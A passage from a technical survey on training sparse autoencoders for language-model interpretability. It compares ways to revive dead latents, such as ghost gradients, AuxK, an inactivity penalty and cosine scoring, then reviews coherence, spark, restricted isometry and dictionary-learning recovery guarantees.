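A month later, Anthropic was less sure about ghost gradients, which had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. The team had also found a bug that marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, and fixing it made the results worse.

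Researchers at Google DeepMind found a likely reason. The factor $\rho$ keeps the extra loss as large as the reconstruction error no matter how many latents are dead, so the last dead latent in a wide dictionary receives a push that thousands would otherwise share. They multiplied the extra loss by the fraction of latents that were dead. After that, treating all latents as dead at the start no longer helped, which suggests that Anthropic's bug had helped by spreading the push over more latents. In their tests, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the original version usually gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than resampling. The corrected version roughly matched resampling, and they saw no compelling reason to switch.

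Ghost grads were also easy to implement incorrectly. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, reported applying the exponential after the ReLU instead of replacing the ReLU with it. A dead latent's ReLU output is always zero, so its ghost activation was always $e^0=1$, and no gradient reached its encoder row. The released autoencoders were still fairly good, but a correct version left fewer dead latents. The undated *A note on ghost grads* describes a couple of independent implementations that mistakenly added the decoder's offset to the dead latents' output. The main reconstruction had already used that offset before the residual was computed, so the dead latents had to cancel it.

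In March 2024, Anthropic reported that after bug fixes and other changes, several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. It also added notes to its January and February updates saying its views on ghost gradients had changed. By April, Anthropic used neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training and neither method lowered the loss.

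The April recipe started each encoder row as a copy of its atom. It also used the same length-weighted L1 penalty as Templeton and colleagues, and increased the penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear which changes kept the latents alive. The team had trained dictionaries of several million latents this way without trouble, but most latents were dead in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary of the same year.

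### The AuxK loss

Gao and colleagues kept the idea of fitting dead latents to the residual and dropped most of the machinery. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. On each token it takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the residual:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert r\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2,\qquad \hat r=\sum_{i\in A}p_i\,d_i ,\qquad \alpha=\tfrac1{32},$$

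where $A$ is the chosen set. In the actual training code, Gao and colleagues also rescale the second error token by token, because the size of the residual changes as the dictionary improves.

Dead latents compete only with one another under this rule. A latent that always ranks 5,000th never enters the top 32, but it may well be among the 512 strongest dead latents, and then both its atom and its encoder row receive gradients. AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation, since the encoder has already calculated every pre-activation. Results depended little on the exact number of dead latents selected or the weight given to the AuxK loss. At very large scale this loss was occasionally an invalid number, and the researchers then set it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

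The earlier figure of up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures came from a dictionary of 2 million latents for GPT-2 small with $k=32$. Gao and colleagues measured a large reduction and credit most of it to AuxK combined with tied initialisation, which starts each encoder row parallel to its atom. With either method or both, the number of dead latents usually spiked early and then fell for the rest of training.

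Gao and colleagues stopped training the GPT-4 dictionary before it converged because they had limited computing power, so its 7% share of dead latents might have fallen further with more training.

Simon and colleagues found that AuxK does little for latents whose pre-activations are negative on every token. It also interferes with latents that fire rarely. If a latent does not fire for 10 million tokens, AuxK starts pulling it towards whatever the dictionary currently fails to reconstruct, even if it already represents something. Gao and colleagues therefore regard 1 token in 10 million as a rough lower limit on how often a latent can fire, although the AuxK loss may be weak enough to allow lower rates. Ghost gradients, which use a window of 2 million samples, would act on a latent that fires at that limit about 82% of the time.

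### A penalty on inactivity

In January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe with yet another revival term, for autoencoders that use JumpReLU. The pre-activation loss applies a small penalty to every latent on every token where it does not fire:

$$\mathcal L_P=\lambda_P\sum_i\max(0,\ \theta_i-p_i)\,\lVert d_i\rVert,\qquad \lambda_P=3\times10^{-6}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold. (The published formula uses the latent's output instead of $p_i$, but the loss's name and description suggest that the pre-activation is meant.) The loss doesn't require a rule for classifying latents as dead or a choice of window. A latent that never fires is pushed up on every token, and a common latent is pushed up on slightly fewer tokens.

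The weight has to be tiny because the term acts so often. A latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 receives gradients from the other losses only on that token, but it receives a gradient from this term on the remaining 99,999. At the suggested settings, the sparsity penalty at the end of training pushes a barely active latent down about 25 million times as hard as the new term pushes an inactive one up. Ignoring reconstruction, the two forces balance for a latent that fires about once in 25 million tokens.

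Ghost gradients and AuxK train dead latents to predict the reconstruction error, but this loss does not depend on that error. Its gradient with respect to a dead latent's pre-activation is the same on every token, so training raises the latent's encoder offset and turns its encoder row towards the average activation. This makes the latent easier to activate on any input. Once it fires, the ordinary losses have to train it to represent something useful.

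Anthropic called the pre-activation loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but gave no figures. It also credited the starting offsets, which it set so that about 10,000 latents fired on each input at first. In a dictionary of 1 million latents, each one therefore starts out active on about 1% of inputs. The sparsity penalty rises from zero over the whole of training. Anthropic had not tested these choices extensively in isolation, so how much the pre-activation loss contributes by itself remains unknown.

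### Latents that fire too rarely

All these methods except the last one wait until a latent has been silent for a fixed time. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) tries to act earlier, on latents that still fire but less often than expected. The expected frequencies are based on the open autoencoders of Gao and colleagues. When the latents are ranked by how often they fire, their frequencies closely follow a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency at rank $i$ is proportional to $1/(i+\beta)^{\alpha}$. For GPT-2 small, the fitted values were about $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=6.8$.

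The rarest latents fired less than the curve predicted. Ayonrinde suggests that a rarely used latent gets few gradient updates, so it becomes less useful and fires even less. A latent counts as dying if it is among the 25% least used and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank. Ayonrinde trains with both AuxK and a new loss that has the same form but uses the dying latents.

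K-SVD and DeSieno's conscience rule compare each unit's use with an equal share. A Zipf curve allows for rarer latents. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, the largest in these experiments, the curve predicts that the least used latent fires about an eighth as often as the average one, and that latent counts as dying only if it fires less than about 7% as often as the average. But the curve describes what earlier autoencoders learned, including their failures, and a language model's own features may not follow it.

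Ayonrinde also offers a stricter remedy, Feature Choice, for the end of training. Ordinary TopK keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each token, whereas Feature Choice keeps the strongest tokens in the batch for each latent. The number of tokens per latent again follows the Zipf curve. Every latent fires in every batch, so none can be dead.

That result follows from the rule and doesn't show whether the latents are useful. Each batch held 1,536 tokens, although training sometimes combined several batches. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear in about one batch out of 6,500, and a latent devoted to it would have to fire on something else in all the others.

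### Cosine scoring

Competition between latents also depends on how the encoder scores them. An inner product grows with the length of the activation vector, and lengths vary a lot between tokens. Most recent language models rescale each vector to a common length before the next layer reads it, so that layer barely sees the difference. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that long vectors therefore win places in the code that they do not deserve. They replace the score with

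$$p_i=e^{\beta_i}\,\lVert y-b\rVert^{a_i}\cos(w_i,\,y-b)+b_{\text{enc},i},$$

where training learns the exponent $a_i$ and the scale $\beta_i$ for each latent. An exponent of 0 ignores length, and an exponent of 1 gives the usual inner product, up to a scale factor.

Most of the experiments use BatchTopK, which keeps the $kN$ largest pre-activations in a batch of $N$ tokens, so whether a token's pre-activation is kept depends on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose one vector has length 60 and a cosine of 0.2 with an encoder row of length one, and another has length 20 and a cosine of 0.5. Their inner products with the row are 12 and 10, so the first scores higher even though the second matches the row's direction much better. If the vector's length is instead raised to the power 0.076, the average learned exponent, the scores before scaling are about 0.27 and 0.63. No latent learned an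 exponent above 0.5.

To see how the score alone affects deaths, Naihin and Stambler switched AuxK off and trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on 50 million tokens from Qwen3-8B:

| Layer | Dead, inner product | Dead, cosine score | Gain in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5 points |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 points |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6 points |

The effect was even larger on Gemma 2 2B, where the usual inner-product score left 54% to 69% of latents dead at three layers and the cosine score left at most 0.1%. But at layer 18 of Qwen, a version of the cosine score with a single exponent for all latents left 85.3% dead, slightly more than the inner product did.

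The new score can also kill latents. A cosine never exceeds 1, so without a learned scale the codes were far too small to reconstruct vectors with a typical length of about 400, and 97% of the latents died. With a free exponent for each latent, in a larger dictionary at layer 27, a few latents gained an early lead, raised their exponents and pushed up the score that the others needed to enter the code. About 43,000 of the 65,536 latents died within 500 training steps, and 83% were dead at the end, although AuxK was on throughout. Naihin and Stambler prevented this by writing each exponent as a shared value plus an individual correction, which lets the whole dictionary adjust to the scale of the data before latents diverge. This change reduced the share of dead latents to 0.4%.

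### The quality of revived latents

A latent counts as alive if it fires once in 10 million tokens, which is a low bar. Most of the evidence about what revived latents contribute comes from evaluating whole dictionaries. Resampling increased the number of latents in the density group that people could interpret, but Anthropic did not score the resampled latents separately.

The autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained with AuxK had a single peak in their density distribution and no ultralow density cluster. This suggests that AuxK does more than turn dead latents into ones that fire once in 10 million tokens. The distribution does not show that the revived latents represent anything, and Wang and colleagues' results with 1 million latents suggest that many contribute little to reconstruction.

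The most detailed measurements come from Naihin and Stambler, who also trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with AuxK at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. At least 99% of the latents were alive with both the inner-product and cosine scores, and reconstruction was equally good. But detecting a known concept with the single best latent gave an average accuracy over eight tasks of 66.7% with the inner product and 81.3% with the cosine score.

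Naihin and Stambler then matched the two dictionaries, pairing latents that fired on the same tokens and had similar atoms. Of the 64,450 alive latents in the inner-product dictionary, 8,661 had a partner. The other 55,789 fired mainly on long vectors, with 86% of their activations falling on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When only the paired latents were available, the gap in accuracy shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. Most of the cosine dictionary's advantage therefore came from latents that the inner-product dictionary lacked, even though nearly all of the inner-product dictionary's latents were alive.

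AuxK may have revived those 55,789 latents without giving them anything to represent, but the experiment does not establish this. About 83% of the inner-product latents at this layer died when AuxK was off, and about 87% of those alive with AuxK on were unpaired. However, the two dictionaries differed in size and training length, and the experiment did not record which latents had ever been dead. The unpaired latents may also carry information that the eight tasks do not test. The inner-product dictionary was 3.5 points more accurate on sentiment, and a language model judged that about 20% of the latents in each dictionary had a clear meaning.

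Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would log every latent that dies and returns and compare those latents with the ones that never died.

There is less evidence on duplicates. In April 2024, Anthropic mentioned that its 2023 set-up, which included resampling, often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in very wide dictionaries. It did not say how many, or whether resampling caused them.

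Resampling can produce exact duplicates if it draws an input for each dead latent independently, because two latents may receive the same one. Training cannot separate these duplicates. With 50,000 dead latents and 819,200 equally likely inputs, about 1,500 pairs of latents would share an input, and favouring inputs with a high loss raises that number. Drawing each input at most once would prevent exact duplicates, but similar inputs could still produce near-copies.

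## Coherence and recovery with a known dictionary

When two latents have nearly the same atom, a code becomes ambiguous because either latent can replace the other. Compressive sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, has theorems about how similar a dictionary's atoms can be without preventing recovery. They take the dictionary $D$ as known and consider a signal $y=Dx$ whose code $x$ has $k$ nonzero weights. They give conditions under which $x$ is the only code that sparse, and conditions under which a practical algorithm finds it.

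Both questions apply to a sparse autoencoder once training has fixed its atoms. If several equally sparse codes fit an activation equally well, the latents that happen to fire do not show what the activation contains.

### Spark and uniqueness

The spark of a dictionary $D$ is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some set of nonzero weights. *Parallel Dictionary Learning Algorithms for Sparse Representations* (Irofti, 2015) gives the classical result that a code with fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ nonzero weights is the sparsest code for its signal.

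To prove this, suppose $x$ and $z$ are codes for the same signal, each with fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ nonzero weights. Then $D(x-z)=0$, and $x-z$ has fewer than $\text{spark}(D)$ nonzero entries. Any set of fewer than $\text{spark}(D)$ atoms is linearly independent, so $x-z=0$ and the two codes are the same.

In the earlier example in the plane, $0.6\,d_1+0.8\,d_2-d_3=0$, so the spark is 3 and the theorem covers only codes with one atom. Codes with two atoms are ambiguous, as the three different codes for $(1,2)$ showed.

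In $n$ dimensions, any $n+1$ atoms are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $n+1$. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that uniqueness can therefore extend to any code with fewer than $(n+1)/2$ nonzero weights. Random atoms have a spark of $n+1$ with probability 1. For 65,536 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, a typical shape for a sparse autoencoder, every code with up to 2,048 active atoms is therefore unique.

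Computing the spark of a learned dictionary of that size is infeasible because the problem is NP-hard, according to *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets* (2011). The spark also doesn't account for noise. Two atoms with an inner product of 0.9 are linearly independent, so they need not lower the spark. But their difference has a squared length of only $2-2\times0.9=0.2$, so a modest reconstruction error can hide a swap of one for the other.

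### The coherence condition

Coherence, $\mu$, is easy to compute, and it gives a lower limit on the spark:

$$\text{spark}(D)\ \ge\ 1+\frac1\mu .$$

Donoho and Elad proved this bound, as *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) notes. To see why it holds, take $s$ dependent atoms with $\sum_j c_jd_j=0$, and number them so that $c_1$ is the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product with $d_1$ gives

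$$|c_1|=\Big|\sum_{j\ge2}c_j\,(d_1\cdot d_j)\Big|\le(s-1)\,\mu\,|c_1| ,$$

so $s$ is at least $1+1/\mu$. Combined with the uniqueness theorem, this means that a code is unique if

$$k<\frac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

Under the same condition, two practical algorithms, orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit, find the code. Basis pursuit looks for the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights among all codes that reproduce the signal exactly. Tropp proved these guarantees for both algorithms in 2004, and *Working Locally Thinking Globally* (2016) reviews them.

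The condition for matching pursuit comes from comparing inner products. Let $x_1$ be the largest weight in the true code and $d_1$ its atom. The signal's inner product with $d_1$ is at least $|x_1|\,(1-(k-1)\mu)$, because each of the other $k-1$ active atoms can reduce it by at most $\mu|x_1|$. The signal's inner product with an atom outside the code is at most $k\mu|x_1|$. The algorithm therefore picks a correct atom if $1-(k-1)\mu>k\mu$, which is the coherence condition rearranged. After each step, the residual is still a combination of the true atoms and orthogonal to those already picked. By the same comparison, the next pick is a new correct atom, so the algorithm finds them all after $k$ steps.

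### The numbers for a sparse autoencoder

A dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions cannot have arbitrarily low coherence. The Welch bound gives the minimum for $m$ atoms in $n$ dimensions:

$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}} .$$

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof of the underlying inequality. The $n$ eigenvalues of $DD^\top$ add up to $m$, because every atom has length one. The squared inner products of all ordered pairs of atoms, including each atom with itself, add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal, so it is at least $m^2/n$. Removing the $m$ self-pairs and dividing by the remaining $m(m-1)$ pairs gives an average squared inner product of at least $(m-n)/(n(m-1))$, and the largest must be at least the average.

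For 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0151. The table shows how many active atoms the coherence condition covers at this coherence and at higher values.

| Dictionary | Coherence | Active atoms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest coherence the Welch bound allows | 0.015 | 33 |
| Random atoms | about 0.10 | 5 |
| Most similar pair at 0.3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Most similar pair at 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 |
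| An exact duplicate | 1 | 0 |

The figure for random atoms is an estimate. Their inner products have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}=0.0156$, and the largest inner product among about 2.1 billion pairs should lie about 6.2 standard deviations from zero.

These figures also assume that the atoms reproduce the signal exactly, which never happens in a sparse autoencoder. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) bounds the error in the code that basis pursuit recovers from a noisy signal. The bound requires $(4k-1)\mu<1$, which allows up to 16 active atoms when $\mu$ equals the Welch value.

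Real autoencoders use more active atoms than the coherence guarantee covers. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods using about 32, 64 and 128 active atoms. Its largest dictionaries had 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions. For a dictionary of that size, the guarantee would cover at most 14 active atoms, even with the lowest possible coherence.

Learned dictionaries are also much more coherent than the Welch bound requires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a dictionary for the language model Pythia-160M in which the atoms of a latent for "the" and a latent for possessive words have an inner product of 0.74. This pair alone reduces the guarantee to a single active atom, as would any pair with an inner product of at least one third.

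Reducing the number of similar pairs lowers coherence only if it removes the most similar ones. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.9, in autoencoders that divide their latents among several expert networks. Feature scaling cut that share by more than half at 16 active latents, but coherence is still above 0.9 if even one such pair remains.

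Like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's average similarity, the average squared inner product can hide duplicates. A dictionary made of sixteen copies of the same 4,096 orthogonal atoms has exactly the minimum average from the Welch argument, but its coherence is 1.

Coherence can also overstate the problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that dictionaries trained with ReLU or TopK often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because the weights cannot be negative. The classical theorems allow weights of either sign, so such a pair counts as a near-duplicate. With nonnegative weights it does less harm, since neither atom can replace the other.

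Another objection is that one similar pair determines the coherence of the whole dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore uses the Babel function $\mu_1(r)$, which adds up an atom's $r$ largest absolute inner products with other atoms and takes the highest total over all atoms. Tropp's condition for recovery then becomes

$$\mu_1(k-1)+\mu_1(k)<1 .$$

Suppose one pair of atoms has an inner product of 0.4 and every other pair has one of 0.015. The coherence condition then covers only one active atom, while the Babel condition covers up to eight. If any pair reaches 0.5, the Babel condition also covers only one.

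### The restricted isometry property

Another way to measure a dictionary is to test whether every small group of atoms is close to orthogonal. The restricted isometry constant $\delta_k$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_k)\lVert x\rVert^2\ \le\ \lVert Dx\rVert^2\ \le\ (1+\delta_k)\lVert x\rVert^2$$

holds for every code with at most $k$ nonzero weights. If $\delta_{2k}<1$, no nonzero code with $2k$ atoms or fewer can produce a zero signal, so the spark exceeds $2k$ and codes with $k$ atoms are unique. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below about 0.71, basis pursuit also finds every such code, and small amounts of noise cause only small errors.

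Candès and Tao showed in 2005 that random dictionaries very probably have a small enough constant for $k$ up to a fixed fraction of $n$, when the ratio $m/n$ is also fixed. More precisely, $k$ can be of order $n/\log(m/n)$. By contrast, the coherence condition allows at most about $\sqrt n/2$ active atoms in a very overcomplete dictionary, because the Welch bound is then close to $1/\sqrt n$.

The better scaling matters only in very large dictionaries. For 65,536 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, standard bounds on the singular values of random matrices guarantee recovery for only about six active atoms, compared with five from the coherence bound.

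The property also fails when two atoms are similar. If their inner product is 0.9, the code $(1,-1)$ on that pair has squared length 2 but produces a signal with squared length only 0.2. This makes $\delta_2$ at least 0.9, which is above the limit even for a single active atom.

Checking the property for a given dictionary is NP-hard. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, explored a related guarantee that depends on which coordinates the atoms use. A random mask, fixed before training, restricts each atom's nonzero entries to a small set of coordinates. Codes are unique if every small group of atoms covers many different coordinates and each atom's length is spread evenly over its own coordinates. In the limit of large dictionaries, random masks can meet the coverage requirement with $k$ proportional to $n$.

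Mendoza-Smith estimated both quantities for trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with $k$ from 16 to 128. None of the dictionaries satisfied the condition, but orthogonal matching pursuit still reconstructed the activations with 15% to 25% less error than the trained encoder. The lower error does not show that matching pursuit found the right codes, because nobody knows the true codes for language-model activations, and a wrong code can reconstruct well.

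### Why revival cannot strengthen the guarantees

All these guarantees depend on the worst pair or group of atoms in the dictionary. Adding an atom creates new groups and leaves the old ones unchanged, so coherence, the Babel function and the restricted isometry constants cannot fall, and the spark cannot rise. Reviving a latent adds its atom to the alive part of the dictionary, so it cannot strengthen any of these guarantees for that part.

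Reviving a dead latent can improve reconstruction even when it raises coherence. With only $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0,1)$ in use, the coherence is 0 and every point in the plane has exactly one code. Reviving $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$ raises the coherence to 0.8, and codes with two atoms are no longer unique. But if each signal may use only one atom, the squared error for $(1,2)$ falls from 1 to 0.16.

The damage to the recovery guarantee depends more on how similar the new atoms are to others than on their number. In 4,096 dimensions, at the lowest possible coherence, the guarantee covers codes with up to 34 active atoms for a dictionary of 32,768 atoms and up to 33 for one of 65,536. Reviving half of the larger dictionary could therefore, in principle, weaken the guarantee very little. But a single revived latent with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to an existing one reduces the guarantee to one active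 atom. An exact duplicate, which resampling can produce, reduces the spark to 2, and then the theorem covers no code with any active atoms.

In practice an exact duplicate does limited harm. If codes were unique before an atom was copied, those that do not use that atom remain unique. The guarantee fails because it must hold for every code, including the few that use it.

Replacing an atom can lower the coherence because it removes the old atom. K-SVD's rule for similar atoms deletes one member of a near-duplicate pair, which lowers the coherence if no other pair is as similar. The new atom can't lower it further and may raise it. If a solver such as matching pursuit searches the whole decoder matrix, the atoms of dead latents already count towards the coherence, so moving them during revival can raise or lower it.

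Choi and colleagues report a case where fewer dead atoms and better reconstruction came with more duplicates. They learned 12,288 atoms for Pythia-160M by solving for each code with an L1 penalty, then tested two additions. One recomputes the weights of the selected atoms without the L1 penalty, and the other penalises similar atoms that are active together.

| Method | Dead atoms | Duplicate atoms | Variance explained |
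|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty only | 9,767 | 2,144 | 69% |
| With recomputed weights | 0 | 3,191 | 92% |
| With recomputed weights and a similarity penalty | 0 | 0 | 93% |

Recomputing the weights removed every dead atom and greatly improved reconstruction, but it left about a thousand more near-duplicates than before. Adding the similarity penalty removed the near-duplicates without making reconstruction worse. Training can therefore keep atoms alive without producing near-duplicates, as long as something in it discourages them.

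Zhang and Wang note that the usual loss, made up of reconstruction error and sparsity, does not directly penalise similar atoms. They suggest that penalties on dead latents may even favour such atoms, because several latents that share one atom but fire in different contexts keep the number of dead latents low without hurting reconstruction or sparsity.

### Average-case results

Worst-case theorems cover every combination of atoms, including combinations that never occur. In the argument for matching pursuit, the $k$ active atoms could all shift a wrong atom's score in the same direction, by up to $k\mu$ times the largest weight in total. If their signs are random, the shifts partly cancel and the total is closer to $\sqrt k\,\mu$ times that weight. Recovery should then be possible for $k$ up to about $1/\mu^2$ instead of $1/\mu$, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

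Tropp made this precise for basis pursuit. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* gives the probability of recovering the code as at least

$$1-2m\,e^{-1/(8\mu^2k)} .$$

The result assumes that the signs of the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and that the active atoms are not close to linearly dependent. The second assumption is likely to hold when the active atoms are chosen uniformly at random from a dictionary that covers all directions evenly. The signals in *Dictionary learning* also have random atoms and signs.

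The constants matter at the size of a sparse autoencoder. For 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, $1/\mu^2$ is 4,369 at the Welch value. With that value, the formula bounds the failure probability at about 0.9% for 33 active atoms and 15% for 40, and it guarantees nothing for 47 or more. At this size, it hardly improves on the worst-case limit of 33.

Experiments with random atoms give much better results than either theorem guarantees. Choi and colleagues built signals from 3,072 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 active. A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.19, which guarantees recovery only up to three active atoms. The researchers first trained a ReLU autoencoder, whose atoms closely matched the true ones (average cosine similarity 0.98). They then solved for each code with those atoms, and the resulting weights had an average correlation of 0.975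 with the true weights.

Interference cancelled in that test even though all the true weights were positive, because the inner products between random atoms are positive about as often as negative. Random signs in the code are therefore not essential. The active atoms were also chosen at random. If a dictionary of 65,536 atoms contains one near-duplicate pair, 50 atoms chosen at random include both members only about once in 1.75 million signals.

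Features in real networks don't always meet the conditions for recovery. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that sparse autoencoders assume nearly orthogonal concepts, whereas concepts at the same level of a hierarchy can have overlapping directions and may also occur together. In a dictionary for the image model CLIP, Choi and colleagues found five atoms for different aspects of beer, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Their pairwise similarities were around 0.5. Of the images that activated at least one atom of a pair, 36% to 57% activated both. These atoms are useful, but too similar for the worst-case guarantee, and they occur together too often for the random-support model. Because their inner products and weights are all positive, their interference adds up.

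Other pairs of similar atoms rarely fire together. In Zhang and Wang's sample, the latents for "the" and for possessive words fired 316 and 57 times, respectively, but only 7 times together. Across many dictionaries, about 21% of pairs with similar atoms fired in largely separate places.

The way an algorithm selects atoms also affects how similar the active atoms are. Costa and colleagues built an autoencoder that selects atoms by matching pursuit. It subtracts each atom's contribution before picking the next, so a near-copy of an atom already picked matches little of what remains. On image models, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* found that this method learned more coherent dictionaries overall but selected less coherent groups of atoms. Restricted isometry on the groups that occur in the data, which Nelson and colleagues measure, may therefore be more informative than the coherence of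 the whole dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues also provide a rough test of how well real dictionaries determine their codes. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions from different random seeds, ran orthogonal matching pursuit with $k=40$, and matched the atoms between runs. The table shows results for autoencoders that allow negative weights. Overlap is the number of atoms that matching pursuit selected in both runs, divided by the number it selected in at least one.

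| Data | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of selected atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random atoms | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-160M activations | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The two Pythia dictionaries were more alike than the two for clustered atoms, yet their codes agreed much less, so differences between the dictionaries probably don't fully explain the disagreement. Unlike the synthetic signals, Pythia's activations are not exact combinations of 40 atoms. When no sparse code fits exactly, many different ones can fit almost equally well.

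## Recovery when the dictionary must be learned

The guarantees based on coherence and restricted isometry assume the dictionary is known. A sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary from the same activations it encodes, so both the atoms and the codes are unknown. Some ambiguity always remains, because reordering the atoms along with their weights, or flipping the signs of an atom and its weights, leaves every signal unchanged. Researchers therefore count a dictionary as recovered if each true atom has its own learned atom that matches it up to sign.

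### Square dictionaries

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gave an early efficient algorithm with a recovery proof. The proof covers dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as dimensions. It assumes that each atom appears in each signal independently with probability $\theta$, that its weights are independent and symmetric around zero, and that the signals contain no noise.

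The proof uses the rows of the code matrix $X$, each of which lists one atom's weights on all the signals. If $D$ is invertible, every row of $X$ is a weighted sum of rows of $Y=DX$. Each row of $X$ is nonzero on a fraction $\theta$ of the signals, while a weighted sum of two rows is nonzero on about $2\theta-\theta^2$ of them, or 19% compared with 10% when $\theta=0.1$. The rows of $X$ are therefore the sparsest vectors that can be built from the rows of $Y$, and once they are known, least squares gives the dictionary.

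Spielman and colleagues note that earlier uniqueness results need $k+1$ signals for every possible combination of $k$ atoms. With 50 atoms and 3 per signal, that is 78,400 signals. Under the random model, on the order of $n\log n$ signals are enough, which for 50 atoms is about 200 times a constant. When atoms are very rare, no method can succeed with a smaller order of signals, because each atom has to appear in at least one.

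The algorithm minimises the sum of absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries, which makes the search practical by turning each one into a linear program. The proof then requires on the order of $n^2\log^2 n$ signals and covers up to about $\sqrt n$ active atoms per signal. With more than about $\sqrt{n\log n}$ active atoms per signal, the method fails with high probability. In simulations with 10 to 60 atoms, K-SVD and online dictionary learning sometimes ended in local optima even when the researchers kept the best of five random starts.

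The row argument fails for overcomplete dictionaries. If there are more atoms than dimensions, the rows of $Y$ span at most $n$ dimensions, too few to contain all $m$ rows of $X$.

### Overcomplete dictionaries

Alternating methods need the codes to find the atoms, and vice versa. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, avoid this circular dependence by grouping the signals before learning any atoms.

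When the atoms are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of two signals is close to zero if they share no atom, and close to 1 or −1 if they share one atom with weights of about ±1. The algorithm links two signals when the absolute inner product exceeds ½. This misses some pairs that share two atoms, because the two contributions can cancel. The algorithm then compares signals in triples to find overlapping clusters, one for each atom. The signals in a cluster vary most along the atom they share, so their main direction of variation gives a first estimate of that atom. A few alternating steps refine the estimates.

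The number of active atoms can be of order $1/(\mu\log n)$, where $\mu$ is the coherence and $n$ is the dimension. This is only a logarithmic factor below what the coherence condition allows when the dictionary is known. But for 65,536 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, $1/(\mu\log n)$ is about 1.2, ignoring the unknown constant factor. It is about 8 at the lowest coherence possible for a dictionary of that size.

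*A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* uses a similar idea. The 2013 paper proves exact recovery from about $m\log m$ signals if every nonzero weight is 1 or −1 and each signal uses at most on the order of $n^{1/5}$ atoms (about 5 in 4,096 dimensions).

### Guarantees near the true dictionary

Other theorems assume that the starting dictionary is already close to the true one. *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2013) analyses a standard procedure that solves for each code with an L1 objective, removes small weights, and recomputes the atoms by least squares. If every atom starts within $1/(2592k^2)$ of its true counterpart, the bound on the error at least halves with each iteration.

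With three active atoms, that starting distance is about 0.00004. The proof also requires $25{,}050\,\mu_1k^3/\sqrt n$ to be below ½, where $\mu_1$ is a constant greater than 1. Even for $k=1$, this requires more than 2.5 billion dimensions. The theorem helps explain why alternating methods converge once they are close, but with these constants it doesn't apply to any real language model.

| Result | Dictionary | Active atoms, up to order | Signals, order | Weights and supports |
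|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square and invertible | $\sqrt n$ | $n^2\log^2n$ | Atoms appear independently and equally often; weights symmetric |
| Arora and colleagues | Overcomplete, coherence $\mu$ | $1/(\mu\log n)$ and $m^{2/5}$ | $(m^2/k^2+mk^2)\log m$ | Similar frequencies; limited co-occurrence; weights average zero and have similar sizes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Overcomplete, $\delta_{2k}<0.1$, close starting point | $n^{1/6}$ | $m^2\log m$ | Every set of $k$ atoms equally likely; weights independent and bounded |

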